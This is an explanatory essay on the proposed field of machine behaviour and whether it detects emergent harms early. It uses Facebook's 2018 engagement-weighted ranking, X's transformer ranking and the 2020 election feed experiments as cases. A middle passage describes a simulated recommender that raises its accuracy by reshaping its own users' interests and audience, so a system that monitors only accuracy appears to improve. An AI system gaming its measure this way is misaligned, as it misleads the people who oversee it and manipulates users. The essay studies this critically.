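# Unexpected problems from deployed AI systems, and whether observing machine behaviour can catch them early

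## The proposal to study machines by what they do

Machine behaviour is what an automated system observably does in its surroundings, and also the name of the field that studies it. These systems include ranking algorithms (software that selects and orders the posts or articles a person sees), social bots (social media accounts run wholly or partly by software) and fleets of driverless cars. Their builders test them before release, but some of the problems they cause appear only afterwards, when large numbers of people, or other automated systems, begin to react to them. Researchers in the field look for such problems by observation and experiment, roughly as a biologist studies animals.

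The computational social scientist Iyad Rahwan and 22 co-authors proposed the field in *Machine behaviour* (2019), a review in the journal Nature. Later that year, in Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan said that a mature version of the field would help researchers better diagnose emergent problems "and maybe anticipate them". Facebook's designers, for instance, might have known early that their news feed would polarise politics and spread misinformation, though this example assumes that it did. Companies might no longer discover only after launching a product that spam was everywhere. Rahwan also imagined driverless cars that signal to one another to smooth traffic around an accident, while each car learns from its own experience. Together, the two processes might produce a pattern of movement that nobody programmed. In another of Rahwan's examples,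 driverless cars have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but one carmaker's vehicles kill far fewer passengers than its rivals' and twice as many pedestrians.

Diagnosing a problem means finding the cause of a harm that people can already see, while anticipating one means knowing about the harm before it happens. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Rahwan said "maybe" only about anticipation.

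### Why code and benchmarks fall short

Rahwan and colleagues began by noting how common algorithms had become. By 2019 algorithms helped to set prices and decide loans, traded shares, directed police patrols, influenced prison terms and matched people for dates. Reading the code would not reveal their effects. A short program can train a model that is too complicated for its makers to interpret. Companies also keep their code and data secret, so outsiders often see only the inputs and outputs. Even full access would not be enough, because a program's behaviour depends on the people and other programs it interacts with, and the program may itself change those surroundings. This last obstacle matters most for early detection because it applies to a company's own engineers as much as to outsiders.

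Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, another of the paper's lead authors, added an argument from the theory of computation in *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, published in Nautilus. They wrote that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that nobody can ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This overstates the theorems, which rule out only a single procedure that would check every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and watching a program run for a while doesn't establish what it will do later. The argument from interaction is better, because even a perfect proof about a ranking algorithm wouldn't cover how its readers behave.

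Builders study behaviour mostly as performance on set tasks, such as whether software labels images correctly or whether a car can drive in rain. Systems with equally good scores can still differ in ways that matter. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Seyde and colleagues, who restricted a controller for simulated machines to two extreme commands, full on and full off. It scored as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, but the same commands could damage physical hardware, which the scores don't measure.

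In *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (2018), Epstein, Payne and colleagues, including Rahwan and Cebrian, tried to measure how far the study of existing AI systems lagged behind the building of new ones. They searched the abstracts of all 7,241 papers from NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, between 1987 and 2017. They counted a paper as introducing a new model if its abstract contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce", and as studying existing models if it contained a phrase such as "we examine" or "we compare" and none of those four. Papers introducing new models accumulated much faster. The measure is rough because a paper that did both counted only as new. Studies of existing systems may also have appeared elsewhere, since AI conferences, as Epstein and colleagues observed, commonly reject papers that offer no technical advance. The count is therefore better evidence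 of what the field rewarded than of how much anyone knew about existing systems.

### What makes a problem emergent

An emergent problem is a harm that nobody designed and that arises from a system's interaction with people, other systems or its surroundings. Rahwan considered a machine's behaviour interesting if an observer could not derive all of it from the machine's design. A washing machine does not meet this test because it is a fairly closed system, and an engineer can list in advance most of the ways it will go wrong.

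Programs can together produce an outcome that none of their code describes. For example, a program that reposts every message containing a certain word can be described in one sentence and involves no intelligence, but its effects depend on who uses the word, who follows the account and what other software is running. A second program of the same kind may repost the first one's reposts, and the first may repost them again. A ranking algorithm that counts reposts as a sign of interest may then show the message to thousands of people, some of whom will share it because it looks popular.

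So the boundary has little to do with how intelligent a machine is. Even washing machines could cross it if a million of them had timers set to start when electricity gets cheap. The surge in demand would be an emergent problem for the power grid, even though every machine worked as designed.

### Four questions at three scales

Rahwan and colleagues organised the research using four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. A complete account of a bird's song, for example, needs to cover both what the bird learned and the history of its species. The same questions can be asked about a machine, such as an imaginary ranking algorithm that keeps putting quarrels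 at the top of people's feeds.

Its mechanism is whatever produces that order when someone opens the feed. Perhaps the software sorts the available posts by its estimate of how likely this reader is to comment on each one. Quarrels would then move up the feed because they attract comments. The posts that people happened to write that day are also part of the mechanism, even though they are outside the code.

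Development covers how this particular algorithm came to work that way. Engineers may have given comments a high weight. The record of past clicks they trained it on may have been full of arguments. Or the ranking may have shifted since launch, as it adjusted to readers' choices or as the company updated it.

Studying a behaviour's function means asking why it persists and whom it benefits. Rahwan and colleagues gave the example of a site that maximises engagement (measurable reactions such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time). Such a site may create filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what suits their existing views, and these may increase political polarisation. But a site that does not maximise engagement may lose out to sites that do, or close. They offered this as a possibility rather than a finding.

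Evolution covers the longer history of an algorithm's behaviour across companies. Programmers reuse old code and copy what worked for rivals, so an algorithm may give weight to comments today because they mattered in an early successful product. The analogy with animals is weakest here, because most animals inherit only once, from two parents, whereas software is designed for a purpose and a single update can change millions of driverless cars at once.

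Different answers lead to different repairs. If the fault is a badly chosen weight, an engineer can lower it. But if quarrels also make the company money, somebody will be under pressure to raise the weight again, so a lasting repair has to change the company's incentives. Rahwan and colleagues thought that computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had given less attention to function and evolution.

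Researchers can ask all of this about a single machine, groups of machines, or machines together with people. For a single ranking algorithm, they might create accounts with different reading histories and compare the feeds, or give the same history to the algorithms of several platforms. For groups, they would watch how the algorithm and a population of bots respond to one another. The 2019 paper's examples include the bots that edit Wikipedia and flash crashes, which are sudden market falls that arise as trading programs interact. When people are included, researchers often study a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes what people do and their actions become its next input. For example, the feed changes what people read, their clicks change the feed, and writers learn which posts do well.

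Two experiments described in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggest why tests of the machine alone will miss things. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. The partner was either a human or a bot, and the researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, which it was. People cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but the difference vanished once they learned that they were playing a bot. Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles, with varying help from automatic braking and steering. By following the pairs over many rounds, and after switching the help off, they found effects on people's willingness to give way to each other that measuring only immediate performance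 would have missed. This limits how early some problems can be found, however carefully people look.

Machine learning researchers and software engineers do most of the existing work on single machines. Emergent problems come from interaction, so most of them occur at the other two scales.

### Knowing early and acting early

Early detection is valuable because people seldom know about a technology's harms while they can still easily change the technology. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a line that appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains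 that this happens because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. By the time anyone proves that a feed promotes quarrels, publishers may be writing for it and advertisers may have planned their budgets around it.

Collingridge's fuller statement of the dilemma, reproduced in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, is that not enough can be known about a technology's harms in its early stages "to warrant controlling" it. There may well be early hints of harm, but not evidence strong enough to justify interference. Methods that turn hints into such evidence sooner would ease the dilemma, but only by improving knowledge, since a company that learns of a harm early can still decline to act. Software is easier to change late than a road or a power station, because an update can alter every copy overnight. The remaining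 difficulty lies mostly in the businesses and habits that depend on it.

Rahwan's suggestion can be tested against an actual case using four dates: when someone recorded the first sign of the problem, when someone warned of it publicly, when investigators established the cause, and when a remedy worked. The detection delay is the time from the first recorded sign to a correct account of the cause. Suppose a platform's complaint log shows a rise in abuse in March 2020, and a researcher publishes a warning that September. In March 2022 investigators use an experiment to trace the abuse to a change in the ranking, and in June 2023 a new ranking reduces it. The detection delay is two years, and the fix took another 15 months.

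Better diagnosis would shorten the detection delay, and true anticipation would produce a warning before the first sign. But people identify the first sign in hindsight, when they already know which of many odd observations mattered. People also warn about harms that never arrive, so a single warning that came true does not show that anyone has a method for predicting harms. Researchers still disagree about the cause of some problems, so the detection delay for those problems cannot be calculated.

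### Objections to the programme

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long opposed talk of machines as agents. Rahwan summarised the worry in the Quanta interview, saying that giving agency to machines takes it, and the responsibility that goes with it, away from people who may be misbehaving. *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (Bryson, 2026) describes AI as a corporate output that at present often serves to blur accountability, though it need not. Bryson's objection concerns responsibility rather than the word "agent", which Bryson defines as any vector of change, including chemicals. Bryson holds that the members of a society assign responsibility to one another as peers, and that robots are not peers. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) had already argued that law and regulation rest on persuading humans to behave in ways that keep other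 humans secure. On that view, the law has nobody to persuade if harm is blamed only on an algorithm.

Rahwan and colleagues replied that a dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone, but it is still worth studying dogs' behaviour to predict bites. This comparison shows that studying a machine need not excuse its maker. It helps less with emergent problems, because a dog usually has one owner, while a feed full of quarrels involves engineers, executives, advertisers, people who run bots and millions of users. None of them designed the result, and the paper assigns responsibility only to the machines' "human stakeholders". Tinbergen's questions partly address this, because asking how a behaviour developed and whom it serves soon leads to asking who set the weights and who profited. A study that stopped at inputs and outputs would not answer Bryson's objection. Cherep and colleagues, who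 favour behavioural research, draw on the history of psychology to warn similarly that researchers who attend only to inputs and outputs will understand less of the behaviour.

Others may object that older fields were already doing all this, and they could cite many examples. Yasseri and colleagues point to research on sociotechnical systems, which since the early 1950s has explained the results of work by both its social and its technical organisation, and to experiments from the 1990s in which people were polite to computers despite knowing they were machines. Bryson's 2026 lecture slides mention a British society for the study of AI and the simulation of behaviour, founded in 1964, and a conference series, begun in 1990, that compares animals with synthetic agents. The reference list of *Machine behaviour* includes a 1981 lecture by Robin Milner on observable machine behaviour.

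Rahwan largely conceded the point, telling the interviewer that the group had "just labeled" a field that was already in the air. The practical argument for the label was that it makes the work respectable to economists and psychologists, who might otherwise think machines a less serious subject than people. There is also some evidence that an older field can neglect new developments. De Winter and Eisma argue in *Ergonomics and human factors* that their own discipline, which studies how people work with machines, lags behind developments in AI, although other members of it dispute that it is fading. The complaint that the field is not new therefore seems right, but early detection depends on whether anybody applied the methods to deployed systems in time, whatever the field was called.

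### The proposal since 2025

Recent versions of the proposal focus on language models (the systems behind chat assistants) and on agents built from them to carry out tasks through a series of actions. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier calls for a behavioural approach, including the 2019 paper, as mostly offering concepts or research agendas. It organises newer experimental findings by scale: single agents, groups of agents, and agents with people. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) opens its chapter on behaviour with the 2019 proposal.

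Matthew Jackson, an economist among the original 23 authors, joined others in a broader agenda that grew out of a workshop in spring 2025. *AI Behavioral Science* (November 2026 draft) covers how to assess AI systems, how to use them as instruments for research on people, and how the two interact. One of its methods is to have a system play games about sharing money or taking risks and infer which objective its choices appear to serve. The result has been shown only for the situations and wordings the researchers tried, and whether it carries over to others is an open empirical question. This seriously limits the method's use for anticipating emergent problems, which tend to arise in situations nobody thought to try.

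Cherep and colleagues ask for tests that examine how an agent reaches a result as well as whether it does. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats, and a test that records only the discount would score them the same. Cherep's proposal is narrower than Rahwan's because it excludes spam filters and credit-risk models as static systems, which turn an input into an output and leave the decision to a person. Rahwan and colleagues included credit scoring, and Rahwan's reposting program is simpler than a spam filter or a credit-risk model.

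## How news-ranking algorithms change what people read and write

People who use social media see only a small part of what they could read. Facebook (2021) counted an average of more than 1,000 available posts per user per day. An average user of X, formerly Twitter, sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. A ranking algorithm selects posts by predicting how each person will react to each one. Writers who want an audience therefore have a reason to produce whatever gets the reactions that the algorithm weights most heavily.

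### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X publishes part of its code, so outsiders can follow the main steps in building a feed. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and accounts they don't. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the version released in 2025 gathered about 1,700 candidates per feed. Filters remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old. For each remaining post, a trained model estimates the probability that the person will like it, reply to it, repost it or react otherwise. The 2025 version made 15 such predictions per post.

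In the notes to its newer code, X (2026) gives the formula that combines the predictions:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

The software multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight, which sets how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results. The weights are positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocking, muting and reporting, so a post that is likely to annoy the reader loses points. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, the software puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The company records what the reader does next, and engineers train later versions of the model on such records.

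The model estimates the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights, and that choice can decide what a reader sees. Suppose either a friend's holiday photograph or a stranger's attack on a local politician could appear at the top of a woman's feed. Only likes and comments count, and a like is worth one point.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 2 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
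|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Attack on a politician | 5% | 4% | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 | 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 |

The photograph ranks first at the lower weight, but raising the weight moves the attack above it. The order flips when a comment is worth five likes. The posts and predictions stay the same, and the attack ranks first even though she would comment on it only one time in 25. The formula also gives an insult the same points as congratulations.

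### Where the loop closes

The woman can react only to what she sees. If the attack is at the top, she may comment on it and close the app before she reaches the photograph. The company's records then contain a comment on a political quarrel and nothing about the holiday. A model trained on those records will raise its estimate of her interest in quarrels, even if her interests haven't changed. They may also change, since people can become absorbed in an argument they would never have looked for. Meanwhile, the stranger sees the comments and writes another attack.

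*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) formally describes this kind of loop. Machine learning usually assumes that a system's inputs come from a fixed distribution, which the system's own decisions don't affect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in that distribution caused by the algorithm itself. If a crash predictor is trained in summer and then used on snowy roads, the distribution of its inputs shifts, but the shift is not auto-induced because the weather caused it.

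Let x stand for the user and y for what the user clicks on. A feed can change P(x), the mix of people who use it, for instance when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. It can also change P(y|x), what a given user is likely to click on, because people tend to find a false story more believable after they have seen it once. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, which improves the system's accuracy, so an engineer who monitors only accuracy will think the system is getting better.

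Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender. Each time it put an article at the top, the user's interest in that topic grew, and the user became more or less likely to return depending on how interesting the article was. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the audience. The researchers then added a training method that runs 20 copies of the recommender and regularly replaces the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also shifted faster. The simulation shows that engineers can enlarge such a drift by changing how a system learns, without changing its goal. It doesn't establish that real feeds behave this way, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation.

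The simulation doesn't include publishers. Real publishers also change the algorithm's input, because they adjust the posts it ranks to match what the ranking rewards.

### Why a short test misses the writers

Companies usually test a new ranking on a small share of users and compare them with everyone else. If a new ranking doubles the reach of quarrelsome posts and 1% of users receive it, a publisher's quarrelsome posts gain only about 1% in total reach. That is too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations, so the publisher goes on writing as before. The test therefore measures how readers respond to posts written for the old ranking. After the launch, the reach of quarrelsome posts doubles, and publishers notice over the following months.

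Running the test for longer doesn't show how the new ranking changes what people write. Even if the company keeps a comparison group on the old ranking after launch, publishers write the same posts for both groups, so both feeds fill up with quarrels. To see the change, researchers have to follow publishers' output over time, or launch the ranking in some countries before others.

Short tests also favour whatever works immediately. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee asked whether ranking was good at all. The employee wrote that use of the site dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off, but that ranking also made it painless to collect friends one hardly cared about, since their posts would seldom appear. The employee argued that this discouraged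 people from sharing personal news, though other employees disagreed. Such an effect would take much longer to appear than a drop in use.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to conversation. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, promised more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. He warned that pages whose posts got few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research that found talking with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and expected people to spend less time on the site.

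Facebook also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. They responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions" and designed the ranking to raise it.

Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff put together the first version of the points system in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and analysed experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment counted as significant if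 it had at least five different words. Metz reported that accepting an event invitation was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz reported 30.

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This was a sensible correction, because the survey had found that people cared more about who responded than how. But it was too small to offset the points for comments. A five-word insult from a stranger still earned 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value.

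A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested three versions on a subset of users before launch. For the reasons above, the company could not have learned much from these tests about how publishers would respond.

### What staff found

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many said that their feeds had got worse. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, tests that August showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day.

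That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to find an audience, and Peretti said that staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher checked the claim and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed, and to 13 other popular publishers and sites, got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments.

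Political parties described the same pressure. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. This is the most direct evidence that the ranking changed what people wrote, but it consists of the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its attacks. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security company's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but the count began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could have caused much of the increase.

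*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. A colleague had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that posts' ranking scores had no upper limit. Facebook demoted harmful posts by halving their scores, but a few had been boosted to scores of up to a billion and stayed at the top, a result the engineers had not designed.

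### What Facebook changed and refused to change

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed that Facebook limit posts that had travelled through long chains of reshares. Facebook's ranking gave extra points to posts that people further down such a chain would probably share or comment on. In tests, reducing these points for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it greatly reduced Facebook's measure of "meaningful social interactions". By then Facebook was treating this measure as a goal in itself, which made it harder to act on evidence that the measure was flawed.

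Facebook took longer to reduce the points its algorithm gave to the angry emoji. Starting in July 2019, staff proposed reducing the points for several emojis, but managers rejected the idea at the last minute, and it failed again later that year. In 2020 Facebook cut the value of all reactions to one and a half times that of a like, and in September it cut the angry reaction to zero. Company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. Activity on the site did not fall, although Facebook had delayed the change for more than a year to avoid such a drop.

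The four dates for the 2018 change are as follows.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First recorded sign | Summer 2018, when users told Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse |
| Public warning | 2019, in an outside report on divisive topics and angry reactions |
| Cause established | In part by spring 2020, through tests that reduced the points for predicted resharing |
| Remedy that worked | Spring 2020 for political and health posts, September 2020 for angry reactions |

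The 2019 report found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns (cited in Nieman Lab, 2021). The public learned of the internal research only in September 2021, when Hagey and Horwitz published it.

Detection took a little under two years if only the tests count, since only they could separate the effect of the ranking from everything else that happened in politics. But staff had a plausible and largely correct account by April 2019, less than a year after the surveys, so the problem was mainly a slow response rather than a failure of detection. Facebook did fail to anticipate the problem, and James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. The executives had some excuse in 2019, because they had precise figures for the benefits while much of the evidence of harm came from publishers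 and parties with grievances. That excuse was much weaker by April 2020, when the tests had shown that a remedy worked.

Facebook disputed the reporting. Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the newspaper had mischaracterised the company's work and attributed "egregiously false motives" to its leaders. He called the central allegation, about how Facebook treated its own research, "just plain false". Facebook did act on some of the research, but it had previously turned down some of the same proposals. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Stone was answering a larger claim than the staff had made. They had found that the ranking rewarded anger and spread falsehoods, and experiments would be needed to show whether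 this made readers more polarised. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with it. His description of the problem is fair, but executives had refused some of that team's proposals.

### X's move to a learned ranking

X made a larger technical change in November 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, has said that the feed has been "purely AI" since then. The new ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants, and X adapted its code from the language model Grok-1. It uses the reader's past activity to predict likes, replies and other reactions, rather than giving an opinion of each post as a chatbot might. X says that it has removed every hand-designed feature and most of the old rules of thumb. The system still ranks posts by a weighted sum of the predictions, so X still decides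 how much a reply counts.

The most detailed evidence about replies comes from before the switch. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their co-authors collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts with those the users professed. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) gives the main results. Users' values had a fairly weak positive correlation (0.302) with those in posts from accounts they followed, and a fairly weak negative one (−0.150) with those in posts the algorithm promoted. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but tended to reply to posts that clashed with them.

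Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but X's documentation gave them up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that weight, if every other interaction counted as one like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the points. This would explain the result well, but the study was observational and did not vary the weight. Bekavac and Mayer add that X's 2025 release left out the weights actually in use. The study appeared in August 2026, nine months after X replaced the system it described.

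Problems with replies continued under the new model. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a boost for posts by people who follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bier as saying that X had noticed data on mutual followers was "missing from the algo". Friends had therefore appeared less often in people's replies, which had come to feel like "a battleground" among strangers. X's notes from May had listed this data among the information the system collects, so someone reading the code could easily have assumed that the ranking used it. When the study came out in August, Bier replied that the prediction of replies had driven ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger) and that X had changed that prediction in July, according to *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026).

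X has since tried to change how people write posts. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick's reading of the code released in early December 2026, describes a label for posts that push people to reply. According to X, predicted replies no longer earn these posts any points, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the rule was in force. Facebook announced a similar policy in 2018, when Mosseri said it would continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting. Publishers still got comments by starting arguments, which people joined without being asked.

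## What experiments on ranked feeds have found

In his example of early diagnosis, Rahwan assumed that Facebook's news feed had made politics more polarised. Researchers test such claims by comparing people who have a ranked feed with people who have a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Some studies compare the posts in the two feeds. Others measure affective polarisation, or dislike of political opponents, usually by having people rate their opponents on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ranking has clearly changed which political posts people see. Its measured effect on how they feel about their opponents has been small or undetectable, but these experiments could have missed a large effect on society as a whole.

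### Which politicians Twitter's ranking favoured

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They measured how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. Their measure was:

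amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

If 2% of the first group and 1% of the second saw a party's tweets, the amplification is 100%. Zero amplification means ranking made no difference to the party's reach.

In Canada, ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In Britain, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing rival in six of the seven countries, and in the seventh, Germany, the difference was small enough to be chance. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to what many people believed.

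The right's advantage disappeared when Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually. This is possible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach 100 people, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each politician's audience. If the audiences stay separate, the party's reach rises from 200 people to 400. If ranking shows both politicians to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200, even though each politician's audience has doubled.

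The study did not establish why ranking favoured the right. It measured what people saw, not what they thought, and a feed could favour one side without making anyone dislike the other.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments on how ranked feeds affect attitudes took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December. Nearly 7,200 adults on Facebook and 8,800 on Instagram received the chronological feed, according to Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*.

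Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of their feed that came from untrustworthy sources was over two-thirds higher, but they saw about half as much uncivil content. Yet they were not significantly less polarised than people who kept the ranked feed, and no more or less likely to vote.

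Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation were 25 degrees on the thermometer, the smallest detectable change would be about three-quarters of a degree.

Other experiments in the same project also found little effect on polarisation. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For one group, they cut posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the person's politics from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. They found no measurable change in affective polarisation or in seven other political attitudes, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In a separate experiment, Guess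 and colleagues removed reshared posts, which Facebook's staff had linked to false content, and found no significant difference in polarisation.

In the most drastic experiment, researchers paid some users to close their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The experiment covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform. Iyer reports that neither fall was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

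### Why three months changed so little

A simple calculation suggests that these experiments would have struggled to detect even an important cause of polarisation. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, which is about 0.026 a year, or a little over 0.006 every three months. If ranked feeds had caused the entire rise in recent years, and a chronological feed stopped it, the two groups would differ by about 0.006 standard deviations after three months. That is a fifth of the smallest effect Guess and colleagues could detect. They could have found a larger effect if a chronological feed quickly reversed years of polarisation, but there was no strong reason to expect that.

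Most people also saw little political content on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw and news 6.7%, so changing the order of the feed mostly rearranged other content. Participants could still watch television and talk about the election, and many may have settled their opinions long before September.

Ranking still influenced the chronological feed, because friends who had the ranked feed chose what to share from what it showed them, and those posts then reached people in the chronological group. The chronological feed also showed people less uncivil content and more untrustworthy content. If the first change made people less hostile and the second made them more hostile, the effects could have partly cancelled out, but the experiment couldn't separate them.

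### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's ranking also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their article on the chronological feed. For part of the experiment, they were comparing that feed with a ranked feed that was more selective than usual in what it promoted.

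Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March 2021. They argued that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, which is equivalent to the increase of over two-thirds described above. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranking's advantage would have been about 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods did not match.

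So the usual ranking may still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have. The criticism weakens the broader conclusion about polarisation more, because comparing a chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked feed can't show that the ordinary ranked feed was harmless. The mild period may also have started before election day. By Iyer's account, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) found in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* that views of widely shared misinformation had dropped to near zero in the two weeks before the vote.

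Guess and colleagues answered in a letter that Science published online. Their original article had acknowledged that another ranking system might have given different results, but that warning is more general than a statement that the ranking had changed partway through the study. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Even if it was, neither the academics nor their readers knew exactly what the chronological feed was being compared with, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

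### Anger, and what readers say they want

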